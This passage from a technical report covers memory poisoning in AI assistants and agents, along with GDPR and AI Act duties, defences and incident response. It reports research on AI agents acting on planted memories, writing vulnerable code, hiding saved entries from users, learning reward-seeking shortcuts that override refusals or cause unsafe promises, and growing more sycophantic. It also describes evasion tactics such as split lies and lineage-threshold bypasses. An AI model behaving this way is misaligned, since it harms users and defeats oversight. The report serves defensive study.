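False preferences and beliefs were easier to plant. Claude saved 64.2% of them, and the other models saved between 88.6% and 99.8%. The attack succeeded end to end 41.0% to 73.9% of the time on related topics, but on unrelated topics it succeeded at most 1% of the time for preferences and beliefs and at most 5% for actions. So a false memory about a removal company would probably do nothing until Mara asked about moving, and a tester who asked about repairs would not find it.

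How often planted memories are saved depends only partly on the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer of them when the surrounding software presented documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's does. Rates were also lower when a separate memory manager, like the one in mem0, decided what to save. The quality of the attack made a large difference too. A simpler attack from earlier work planted less than 5% of its false memories in either GPT model, and in Claude it planted none of its false memories about actions.

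The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public website of each of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These attacks had already worked in the main tests, which explains Claude's high failure rate here. The result confirms that the attack works on real products, but it does not show how often.

### The effect of saving more

Dash, Ge and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, and used it to compare two personal agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both ran the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between them comes from their software.

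OpenClaw saved the planted instruction in 34% of cases, and 17% of those memories influenced its behaviour in a later session. HERMES saved it in 67% of cases, and 65% of those memories influenced later behaviour. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

HERMES saves more freely than OpenClaw. The difference was greatest for false statements that contained no command, of which HERMES saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. HERMES also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Both features of HERMES help an attacker as well as helping it remember what its user wants.

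The benchmark has two main limits. It used only one model, which is weaker than the models behind the main commercial assistants. For email and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly and labeled it untrusted, whereas a real agent would have to fetch the text and might see no label. The comparison between the two agents is more useful than either rate alone.

### One email and no second attempt

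An attack is much less dangerous if the user notices it, because the user can then delete the false memory. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, therefore count an attack as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, its reply gives the user no sign of this, and the memory changes the agent's behaviour in a later session.

The MemGhost attack uses a single email. The attacker knows the victim's address and that an agent processes the mail, but not which model the agent uses or what its memory contains. The attacker can practise on their own agent but gets only one attempt on the victim's, with no feedback. The victim may be away from the computer, since such agents can check the inbox on a schedule and report only what seems urgent.

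The researchers ran a real email server and put one hostile message among ordinary ones. In 56 cases reserved for the final test, MemGhost met all three conditions 49 times (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 40 times (71.4%) against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other agents and with mem0 as the memory.

These rates are end-to-end, which makes them more worrying than the 60% to 89% for sleeper memories, but they depend on two assumptions. The later session always included a question that matched the planted memory, but a real user might never ask one. The researchers also assumed that users do not watch the agent's calls to other programs or routinely read its memory. That is probably true of most people, but a user who checked the memory page might find the entry.

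### Instructions that are already in memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which read notes and rules from text files in the user's working folder. The researchers wrote hostile instructions into these files themselves, so their tests began with the entries already in place. They had briefly tried to get the agents to write the instructions by showing them outside text, but this did not easily succeed.

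That seems to conflict with MemGhost's 71.4% success rate against an agent built on Claude Code. The difference may come from the effort put into the attack, since Zhang, Zhao and colleagues optimised theirs on practice agents before the final test. The agents may also guard a file of working rules more carefully than a store of facts about the user.

The researchers gave each agent a normal task and recorded how often it carried out the planted instruction, in ten trials per model.

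| Model | Add code that reveals a private key | Install a package with known security flaws | Recommend a particular credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The columns cannot be compared with each other because each instruction was in a different file. The last column also includes any trials in which a model would have recommended the card anyway, although Opus's 0% suggests that not every model would.

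GPT-5.2's result for the flawed package was 0%, but the model still treated the instruction as legitimate, copied it into the agent's most trusted file, and told the user to install the package. A score based only on completed actions would have made this behavior look safe.

A model can also refuse an instruction and leave it in place. In a longer test, each agent did a task, then an unrelated one, then another like the first. Opus never revealed the key, but the instruction was still in the file after all ten runs. Opus also recognised the credit card rule as an attack and suggested that the user delete it, but the rule was still there after nine of the ten runs. If the user later switches to a cheaper model, that model will read the same file.

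Haiku added the harmful code in 60% of the first tasks and 100% of the last ones. The code from the first task stayed in the project, and by the last task it looked like an established practice. Removing the instruction from the memory file would not have removed that code.

### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant memories in visitors' AI assistants. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source.

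Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools for making such buttons are advertised as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

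Microsoft's figure of 50 is a count of attempts and does not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later recommendations changed. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. The stories in its post about a ruined business and a child's unsafe game are hypothetical. However, the count covers only links in email that Microsoft could see, so it probably misses many buttons on websites.

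This method can work where a hostile document might fail, because the request arrives in the box where users type. An assistant designed to be cautious with outside documents may still treat the request as the user's own. An employee of the association could click such a button on a boiler manufacturer's website, and months later the assistant could favour that manufacturer when she compares quotes.

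### What each attack needs and how it might show

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How long the effect can last | How it might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted document | A way to get text into a source that the system indexes | Until someone removes the document, its chunks and any cached answers | Different users get the same wrong answer, and the log names the same source each time |
| MINJA | An account, and a memory that several users share | As long as the hostile records remain | Records from one account influence other people's requests |
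| Sleeper memory | One document that the user gives the assistant | As long as the entry or a note written from it remains | The user finds a memory that does not fit anything she said |
| MemGhost | The user's address, and an agent that reads the mail | The same | The reply shows nothing, but the memory may list the entry |
| Instruction in a memory file | A way to change the file, such as a shared template that the user copies | Until someone removes it and whatever the agent made by following it | The file's history shows a change, or the agent warns the user |
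| "Remember" button | One click | As long as the entry remains | The memory page names a company as a trusted source |

The experiments with agents tested only one or two later sessions, so they do not show how many planted memories survive months of summarising. Some may fade as the model rewrites its notes, but others may outlast the original entry. The survey describes an attack called Zombie Agents in which later memory updates renew the hostile instruction.

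A planted document is probably the easiest to notice, because many people may see the wrong answer and one of them may know better. Only Mara sees the assistant's recommendations to her, and one based on a false preference looks like good service. Her memory page may not help much, because such pages left out many stored facts in the audit of commercial assistants.

Whether the agent mentions the entry depends on the product. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, gave coding agents memory files that encouraged insecure code. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, which they ran with two open models, mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which developers may never read. A warning did not reliably mean the code was safe, because agents that identified the file as an attack still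 wrote vulnerable code.

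## Preventing, tracing and undoing poisoning

The GDPR requires operators to protect personal data from tampering as well as theft. Under Article 5(1)(f), controllers must ensure its integrity and confidentiality. Article 32 binds processors as well as controllers, and covers the ability to restore data promptly after an incident. Both articles require measures appropriate to the risk, so a memory that can affect whether someone keeps their flat needs more protection than one about bin collections.

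A false memory can be a personal data breach even if no outsider has read anything. Article 4(12) defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. If a forged email makes the assistant record that Mara is moving out, that is probably a breach. If the model misreads a genuine message, the association has inaccurate data to correct but probably no breach. A false phone number in a leaflet, however dangerous, isn't a personal data breach because it concerns no individual.

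Article 33 gives the controller 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It must document every breach, even those it does not report. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would limit notification of the authority to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours, so operators should check which text is in force.

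Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning among these attacks, but only as manipulation of training data. A false entry in a retrieval store fits better under another listed attack, inputs designed to make a model err.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes software security guidance that covers both kinds of store. In entry LLM08 of its 2025 list for language model applications, which concerns weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, it recommends accepting data only from verified sources and logging retrieval. Entry ASI06 in its list for agents concerns memory poisoning, which *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) summarises as lasting corruption of memory that influences later decisions. These entries are not law, but Article 32 requires operators to take account of the state of the art,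 and an authority could reasonably ask why an operator ignored them.

### Checking what enters the store

The simplest check is to accept entries only from known writers, each of whom signs what they add. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks. The signatures stopped entries from unregistered writers but missed both attacks in which the agent saved the hostile text, because the agent's signature was valid. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes the same weakness with a hijacked plug-in, whose forged entries carry valid signatures and can look ordinary. A signature would not have stopped the plumber's leaflet either, because an employee added it in good faith.

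Checking the content of new memory entries works well against hidden instructions but badly against false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 false statements in a memory that an assistant used to answer 120 questions. One, for example, said the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The memory software, which Karunanidhi develops, screens new entries with fixed rules and a language model, but it rejected none of the false statements. In a separate test, the screening caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

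A scanner cannot detect from the text alone whether "Mara has given notice" is true or false. The association can check the statement against its tenancy system, which records every notice.

An attacker who knows about such checks can also split a lie into parts. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three messages to a company's agent. The first says there are two systems for releasing software, the second says the new one is faster, and the third gives an address for it that the attacker controls. Each message looks harmless by itself. Across 1,227 test cases, false memories changed the behaviour of ten undefended models 55% to 67% of the time. Checking new entries for consistency greatly reduced attacks with a single false record, but often failed against split lies and instructions that take effect only in a particular situation.

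Stricter filters can make a memory useless. In one test described in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter rejected all 23 candidate memories, so the attack failed but the memory stayed empty. A milder check can cause little disruption or overhead. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) had a model screen every turn of five harmless conversations three times. The model blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), and the screening added 1.5% to the tokens the system used.

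### Asking someone to confirm

Dash, Ge and colleagues recommend narrow rules on what an agent may save. An operator can also require a person to approve each new memory, though approving everything soon becomes tedious.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, describe a system that checks outside text when an agent uses it. The system lets the text into memory but hides it from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches the hidden text and passes on references to what it finds. Before the main model can read a value or use it in a sensitive action, an approver sees the exact value, its source and the user's instruction. Jiang and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that hidden text can influence the agent only through what the approver sees. The proof assumes that whatever the approver accepts is trustworthy.

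They tested the system with four models and different approvers. The usefulness score, out of 100, combines seven kinds of ordinary memory task.

| Approver | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0–10% | 86–96 |
| Always decides correctly | 0% | 86–96 |
| The agent's own model | 0% | 79–90 |
| A small model (Qwen, 4 billion parameters) | 0% | 50–80 |

Most of the protection came from hiding the text, since few attacks succeeded even when the approver accepted everything. Wrong refusals by the agent's own model lowered scores by one to seven points. The small model lowered one agent's score by 40 points.

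Jiang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their text to fool the approver. A busy employee who sees "Mara has given notice", with an email listed as its source, might well accept it. An approved value also stays approved for the same tool, so one mistaken approval can have repeated effects.

### Trust labels in the search results

Software can label each entry by how it arrived and rank outside text lower. Karunanidhi's system does this with a weighted sum:

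score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × trust

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside text. An outside entry therefore ranks above a user's entry if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w₂ / w₁, where w₁ is the weight on similarity and w₂ the weight on trust. With the product's default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, the margin is 0.175. The planted statements copied the wording of the questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the default setting made no measurable difference.

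Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi labelled the correct evidence as outside text, with no attack, accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 4.2% because none of that evidence reached the model. Mara's emails come from outside the association, so these weights could hide them from the assistant. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of outside text in the results instead, but has not tested this.

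*Membrane* (2026) reports that cutting the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth kept all planted entries out of the results, even when the attacker knew the design and wrote directly to the store. Karunanidhi's result is a reason to test how many genuine entries this weighting would also hide.

Letting a model judge each retrieved memory is not obviously better. In Bhowmik's test, such a model dropped 2.2% of harmless memories, which affected 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two. The drops had no detectable effect on accuracy, probably because many of the memories were not needed for the answer.

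### Labels that survive summarising

A label on the original email does little if the model's summary of it counts as trusted. MemLineage therefore gives every memory a signed derivation record. The record contains the author, hashes of the source and the prompt, the time, a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and the memory's parents. Each parent p has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new memory c. The new level is the least trusted level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

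L(c) = max { L(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

If the assistant writes a note based on a forged email, a weekly summary based on the note, and a profile entry based on the summary, all three inherit level 3 as long as each weight is above τ. The signature covers the level, so nobody can change the level without invalidating the signature. The software also adds a hash of each record to a Merkle tree. When it deletes a memory, it keeps the hash and adds a marker with the ID and a reason, which should be a code rather than a description.

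### Requiring several passages to agree

A system can also answer from each passage separately and combine the answers, so one false passage has limited influence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes RobustRAG, which uses this method to guarantee a minimum answer quality if the number of false passages stays below a limit. A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to agent memory. It compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats disagreement as a warning.

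When Jiang and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with a RAG store, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Kimi K2.5 only from 80% to 70%. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 25% of the time with the defence and 20% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The defence also lowered the usefulness score from 82 to 34 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 99 to 83 with GPT-5.4.

An attacker who expects a majority vote can plant several matching entries. Such a vote would have failed in the PoisonedRAG experiment, where nearly all the retrieved passages were planted. The system should therefore count sources rather than passages and treat everything from one sender as a single source. This works well for facts that appear repeatedly in a document index, such as the emergency number. It works less well for agent memory, because Mara may mention something only once and nobody else can confirm it.

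### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The last defence leaves the memory in place but restricts what the agent may do on the basis of it. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, MemLineage checks the labels of the memories that supplied the action's details. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or replace an untrusted detail with one from an approved source. The assistant could still mention a message about Mara's departure, but it could not advertise her flat until the tenancy system confirmed the notice.

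In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, this stopped all three attacks. With a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the attacker's action took place in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. They also gave six banking tasks to an agent they had made gullible. All six attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it. The agent completed two of the six tasks when the gate only refused, and four when the gate could replace the attacker's details.

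Tracking individual details allows more legitimate actions than blocking every sensitive action whenever the prompt contains untrusted text. In 13 scripted cases with both trusted and untrusted text, tracking allowed nine legitimate actions and blocking allowed none.

Ouyang and Hou also tried three ways to bypass their own default settings, and all three worked. If the agent saves a memory without recording its parents, the software treats it as trusted. An attacker can also mix hostile text with so much trusted text that the hostile text's weight falls below the threshold. Finally, the weight can shrink over several summaries. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 70% of the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, below a threshold of 0.3.

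Stricter settings blocked all three. Refusing sensitive actions based on memories without parents also blocked one of the four legitimate workflows, in which the agent acted on a reminder the user had saved directly. The simplest way to avoid weak weights is to give everything in the prompt a weight of 1, though a larger number of harmless memories then inherit the untrusted label.

### From a bad answer to its source

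Some false entries will get through these defences, so the operator needs to be able to trace them. The log shows which items the search returned for a bad answer, but not which of them caused it. Gao and colleagues find the responsible item by removing one item at a time and asking the question again. If r is the original answer and r₋ᵢ the answer without item i, the item's influence is the difference between them:

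Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

They also remove items in pairs and calculate Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − d(r, r₋ᵢⱼ). If a changed answer counts as 1 and an unchanged one as 0, two items A and B can give these results:

| Cause of the bad answer | Without A | Without B | Without both | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B, each half of a lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B, two copies of the same lie | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

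In the last row, removing one item at a time would wrongly clear both copies. If there were five copies, removing pairs would miss them too. An investigator should also give the model each item by itself, which exposes copies but not half-lies. For ten retrieved items, the full set of tests is ten single removals, 45 pair removals and ten tests of one item alone. The investigator should repeat each test because answers can vary by chance.

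The survey cites RAGForensics as evidence that investigators can trace poisoned answers to passages in a fixed document collection. In agent memory, the item that caused the poisoned answer may be a summary, so the investigator next traces it back to an original message or document, then checks what else came from the same sender.

The next step is to trace forward from the false entry. The lineage shows everything the model wrote from it, and the log shows every answer that used any of those items. Chae and colleagues found that a record of only the supporting parents can be enough for correcting errors. Stopping at the original entry, however, would not be enough. In a study cited by the survey, removing harmful procedures from an agent's memory recovered little of its lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more.

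### A false notice to leave

Suppose an email reaches the lettings mailbox on 20 May from an address one letter different from Mara's. The assistant reads it and saves "Mara has given notice and leaves on 30 June". On 10 June a stranger rings Mara's bell to view the flat, and Mara complains.

1. Quarantine the entry immediately, so that searches skip it but investigators can still read it. Pause memory writing and sensitive actions for Mara's account, and save the email and the relevant log entries in a locked store. Record the time, because the 72 hours may already be running.
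2. Check the claim. The tenancy system contains no notice, and the sender's address is false.
3. Compute the entry's lineage closure and quarantine that too. Look for other entries from the same address.
4. Repair each item, as in the table below.
5. List the affected answers and actions. The assistant told four applicants that the flat would be free, arranged one viewing and cancelled a repair. Staff have to contact the applicants and book the repair again, because restoring the memory does not undo any of this.
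6. Notify. Strangers may visit Mara's home and she could lose her flat, so the association should report the breach by 13 June and tell her without delay. Article 19 also requires it to inform anyone who received the false data, such as the city's housing office, that it has corrected the record, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
7. Close the route. From now on, the assistant accepts a notice only from a logged-in tenant account. Ask about Mara's tenancy again after the next weekly summary, in case a copy has survived.

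| Item | Written from | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Mara has given notice" | The forged email | Delete it, and keep the locked copy only as long as the investigation needs it |
| Weekly summary of 24 May | The false entry and a message about a window | Rewrite it from the message about the window |
| Profile entry, "Leaving in June" | The weekly summary | Delete it |
| Vacancy list, with her flat free from 1 July | The false entry | Remove her flat and keep later changes to other flats |
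| Cached answers about July vacancies | The vacancy list | Delete them |
| Repair note, "Tap can wait for the next tenant" | The profile entry and her request | Rewrite it from her request |

### Restoring a backup without restoring erased data

The association might prefer to restore the backup from the night of 19 May, the last one before the forged email. That would remove the false entry and everything written from it in one step. But it would also discard three weeks of genuine memories from every tenant and restore the record of Mara's back operation, which the association erased in early June.

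Repairing six items is clearly better here. If the damage were too widespread to trace, the association might have to restore the backup after all. The survey defines a correct rollback from the present time t to an earlier time t₀ as

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

where L is the memory that the assistant can use, and Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules to the old version. Few systems can do this. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life of an agent's memory.

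The order of the steps matters. If the weekly summary job runs before the software has reapplied the deletions, the model will read the restored message about Mara's operation and write a new memory from it. That memory will have a new ID, so the deletion list won't catch it. A safe restoration goes as follows:

1. Restore the backup on an isolated machine, with the assistant, summary jobs and indexing turned off.
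2. Fetch the current deletion list from outside the backup and delete every item on it, including its chunks, embeddings and log lines. If the association erased data by destroying keys, make sure that the restoration has not brought back an old copy of the key store.
3. Reapply later corrections, withdrawals of consent and changes to access rights. Otherwise the assistant could return to a fact that a tenant has corrected, or show lettings files to an employee who has moved to repairs.
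4. Add back the genuine entries written since 19 May, leaving out the forged email, its descendants and anything that tenants have since had erased.
5. Rebuild the index and start with empty caches.
6. Search for the deleted IDs and for "operation" and "surgery", then ask the test questions about both Mara's health and her tenancy.
7. Connect the restored store to the assistant, and delete the temporary copies and the poisoned version once the investigation no longer needs them.

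## Overseeing changes in behaviour that come from memory

An assistant can get worse even if no attacker has planted anything in its memory and the model's weights are unchanged. Suppose tenants give the association's assistant high ratings whenever it promises a repair visit within 24 hours. After a few months, it saves a note in the memory shared by all its conversations: "Promise a visit within 24 hours, because tenants like it." The contractors need ten days for a dripping tap, so Mara stays at home for a plumber who doesn't come.

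Developers usually test a model before release, with an empty store. Ding and colleagues explain that this was enough when agents forgot everything after each task, because the designer only had to check that the current prompt was clean and the current actions were authorised. Once an agent keeps notes between tasks, the same harmless request can produce a different answer a month later, from a combination of model and memory that nobody has tested.

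### Refusals and shortcuts

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a standard set of real software bugs three times and write down strategies that helped. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt. With the strategies included, refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused this or whether any long programming advice in the prompt would have had a similar effect.

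In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent had earned good feedback by reassuring people, so it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases when given the history and never without it. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the experiment shows that models follow such a record but doesn't measure how often one arises.

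In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent behaved safely until about the 60th, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, but the abrupt change is a reason to test after important memory updates as well as on fixed dates.

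### Separating memory from other changes

Counting an assistant's mistakes over time does not show whether memory caused them. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant with and without memory on the mailbox of an employee at the US energy company Enron, using emails from the months before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated in both cases as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

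The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They saved a read-only copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 questions to each copy. For a set T of questions and a memory built from ℓ interactions, the rate of violations caused by memory is

q(ℓ) = (1 / |T|) × Σ U(x, ℓ)

where the sum covers every question x in T. U is 1 if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved item. Otherwise it is 0.

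Researchers tested eight memory designs on simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, and on Enron emails. In the simulations, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that kept a lot and searched widely. It stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a design that used only recent exchanges. These rates do not apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a violation in a trial run. The rate rose in the same way for a random set of harmless questions, but was lower overall.

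Shuffling the interactions left most of the rise in place, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order. Summaries caused some of the violations. In one example, a summary merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the assistant promised a third employee £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that run programs on a user's computer. Each agent had a saved workflow that could expose passwords or keys, and the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. Exposures rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on the other.

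### Agreeing with the user

Memory can also increase sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied two weeks of real chats by 38 US students. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models invented user profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used memory software to process conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let agents decide whether to save a user's claim, and *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied ready-made memories.

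| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Personal advice with a memory profile and without one | Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, with no significant change for GPT-5.1 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The user's profile placed before the question, and no profile | Up 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini |
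| Bensal and colleagues | GPT-5.2 on moral questions, with mem0 and with the full chat | 41.2% with mem0 and 5.7% with the chat |
| Mao and colleagues | Later answers that relied on the claim, if the agent had saved it and if not | 68.1% if saved and 35.6% if not |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 18 models with memories chosen to cause failures | Median failure rate of 97% |

The 97% comes from a deliberately hard test, for which a search procedure selected scenarios that made models fail. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' average is the more cautious estimate, because they counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Giving models another person's profile changed little. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found more deferential wording with memory on, but its word clouds do not measure how often the answers were wrong.

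Saving may not explain all of the difference that Mao and colleagues found, since an agent that agrees with a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it. When they compared runs of the same task, a gap of 28.4 percentage points remained. In a more direct test, they firmly instructed MiniMax-M3 not to save the claim. In one agent, the share of runs in which the model saved the claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%.

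Newer models failed less often. In the same agent, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. But the newest models in the study still failed in 40.8% of runs when the agent had saved the claim and in 16.8% when it had not.

Memory can correct errors as well as spread them. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations where the user was right, mem0 led the model to correct about 87% of its initially wrong answers on moral questions, though the margin of error was wide. When a mistaken user accepted a correction, the sycophancy rate with mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Much of the harm seems to come from saving the user's claim without the assistant's objection. Replacing mem0's extracted facts with summaries of both sides of the conversation reduced sycophancy from 41.0% to 12.8% and slightly improved factual recall.

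This seems to contradict Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who found more violations in designs that often retrieved summaries, but the two studies measured different harms. A summary of one conversation can preserve a correction, while a summary covering several people can mix up their circumstances. An operator has to test its own design for both harms.

### What oversight can consist of

The simplest control is a comparison with memory switched off, which shows whether memory caused a bad answer and whether it helps at all. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes accepting a memory system only if

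U ≥ u_min > U₀

U is the agent's score on permitted tasks that need memory, U₀ is its score with memory off, and u_min is a minimum set before the test. Without this condition, an operator could make memory safe by restricting it so much that it no longer helps with these tasks.

Version numbers let an overseer test the system on the same questions with yesterday's memory and today's, and find the entry that changed the answer. For realistic results, the test store should be as large and varied as the live one, but with invented tenants instead of real ones.

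Some memory entries need more attention than others. Ding and colleagues distinguish evidence, preferences, policies, skills and commitments that an agent can carry out. "Mara's tap drips" is evidence, but "Promise a visit within 24 hours" acts as an instruction, so a person should review it. Entries in shared memory should also need approval, because they affect everyone who shares it.

If behaviour changes unexpectedly, the operator can reset the memory to an approved version or freeze it, so that the assistant can read it but not write to it. The survey describes VerificAgent, a system in which people check candidate memories before the software freezes them.

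Warnings in the prompt help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Mao and colleagues tried three corrections after MiniMax-M3 had saved claims. On questions about the same subject, one agent's failure rate fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took back the claim in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to edit the note. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified worked best, reducing the rate to 27.8%.

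### Verifiable Memory Governance

The survey combines such controls in a framework called Verifiable Memory Governance, which requires a system to have five capabilities at once. Research prototypes and some products implement parts of the framework, but the survey reports no system that has passed tests for all five.

One prototype the survey describes, ChronoMem, restores snapshots of a whole memory. The table also includes systems from earlier sections.

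| Capability | What the operator must be able to show | Working example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | An authenticated source had permission to write each entry | MemLineage signs entries | A permitted entry can still be harmful |
| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace each entry to its origin through every summary | MemLineage and Linera record parents | It is hard to prove that a live system's record is complete |
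| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries the requester may read | Databases filter by permission | Summaries of several entries need a separate check |
| Rollbackability | The operator can restore an old version under today's deletions and access rules | ChronoMem restores snapshots | Restoring memory does not recall an email |
| Verified forgetting | In tests, a deleted item reappears no more often than a stated limit | Linera makes derived notes unreadable | Other messages may reveal the same fact |

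Permission filters are probably the most mature, because databases already offer them. None of the five would necessarily stop the 24-hour note, because the assistant had permission to write it, its origin is clear and every tenant's conversation may use it. The framework lets an overseer find and reverse a bad entry, but someone still has to judge whether the entry is bad.

### What current platforms offer

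The survey compares two memory products as their developers described them in 2025. mem0 lets a model add, update or delete entries, and one version keeps outdated relations with their dates. Its description includes no approval step for new entries and no way to roll back changes. MemOS has version numbers, separate permissions for reading, writing and sharing, snapshots and rollback. Some of the people who wrote the survey also developed MemOS, but they acknowledge that its controls need testing, for instance to see whether deleting a memory also deletes copies derived from it.

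OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, so an operator can track every change with ordinary version-control software. OpenClaw saves reusable procedures only after the user turns on a plugin. Hermes-Agent, the other agent Mao and colleagues tested, has a background process that rewrites memory by default, so a version history has to record those edits as well as new entries.

Zep comes closest to a review process for shared procedures. According to the survey, it keeps versions of each procedure and traces their parts to the tasks the agent learned them from. If someone deletes the record of one of those tasks, Zep withdraws the procedure until it is repaired. A procedure must also pass an admission check before another group can use it. Ordinary consumer assistants offer less, because a memory page shows at best the current entries, and the audit described earlier found many facts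 missing.

### Does a growing memory "continue to learn"?

It is unsettled whether the AI Act's rule on feedback loops, in Article 15(4), covers the memory of an agent whose weights stay fixed. Recital 128 supports including such memory, because it describes continued learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions.

That description fits the 24-hour note well, because the assistant wrote a rule from its own results and then followed it, but it fits a new repairs handbook badly, because an employee chose and added it. A court could therefore treat agent memory and document indexes differently. Until a court rules on this, a provider of a high-risk assistant would be wise to test for feedback loops.

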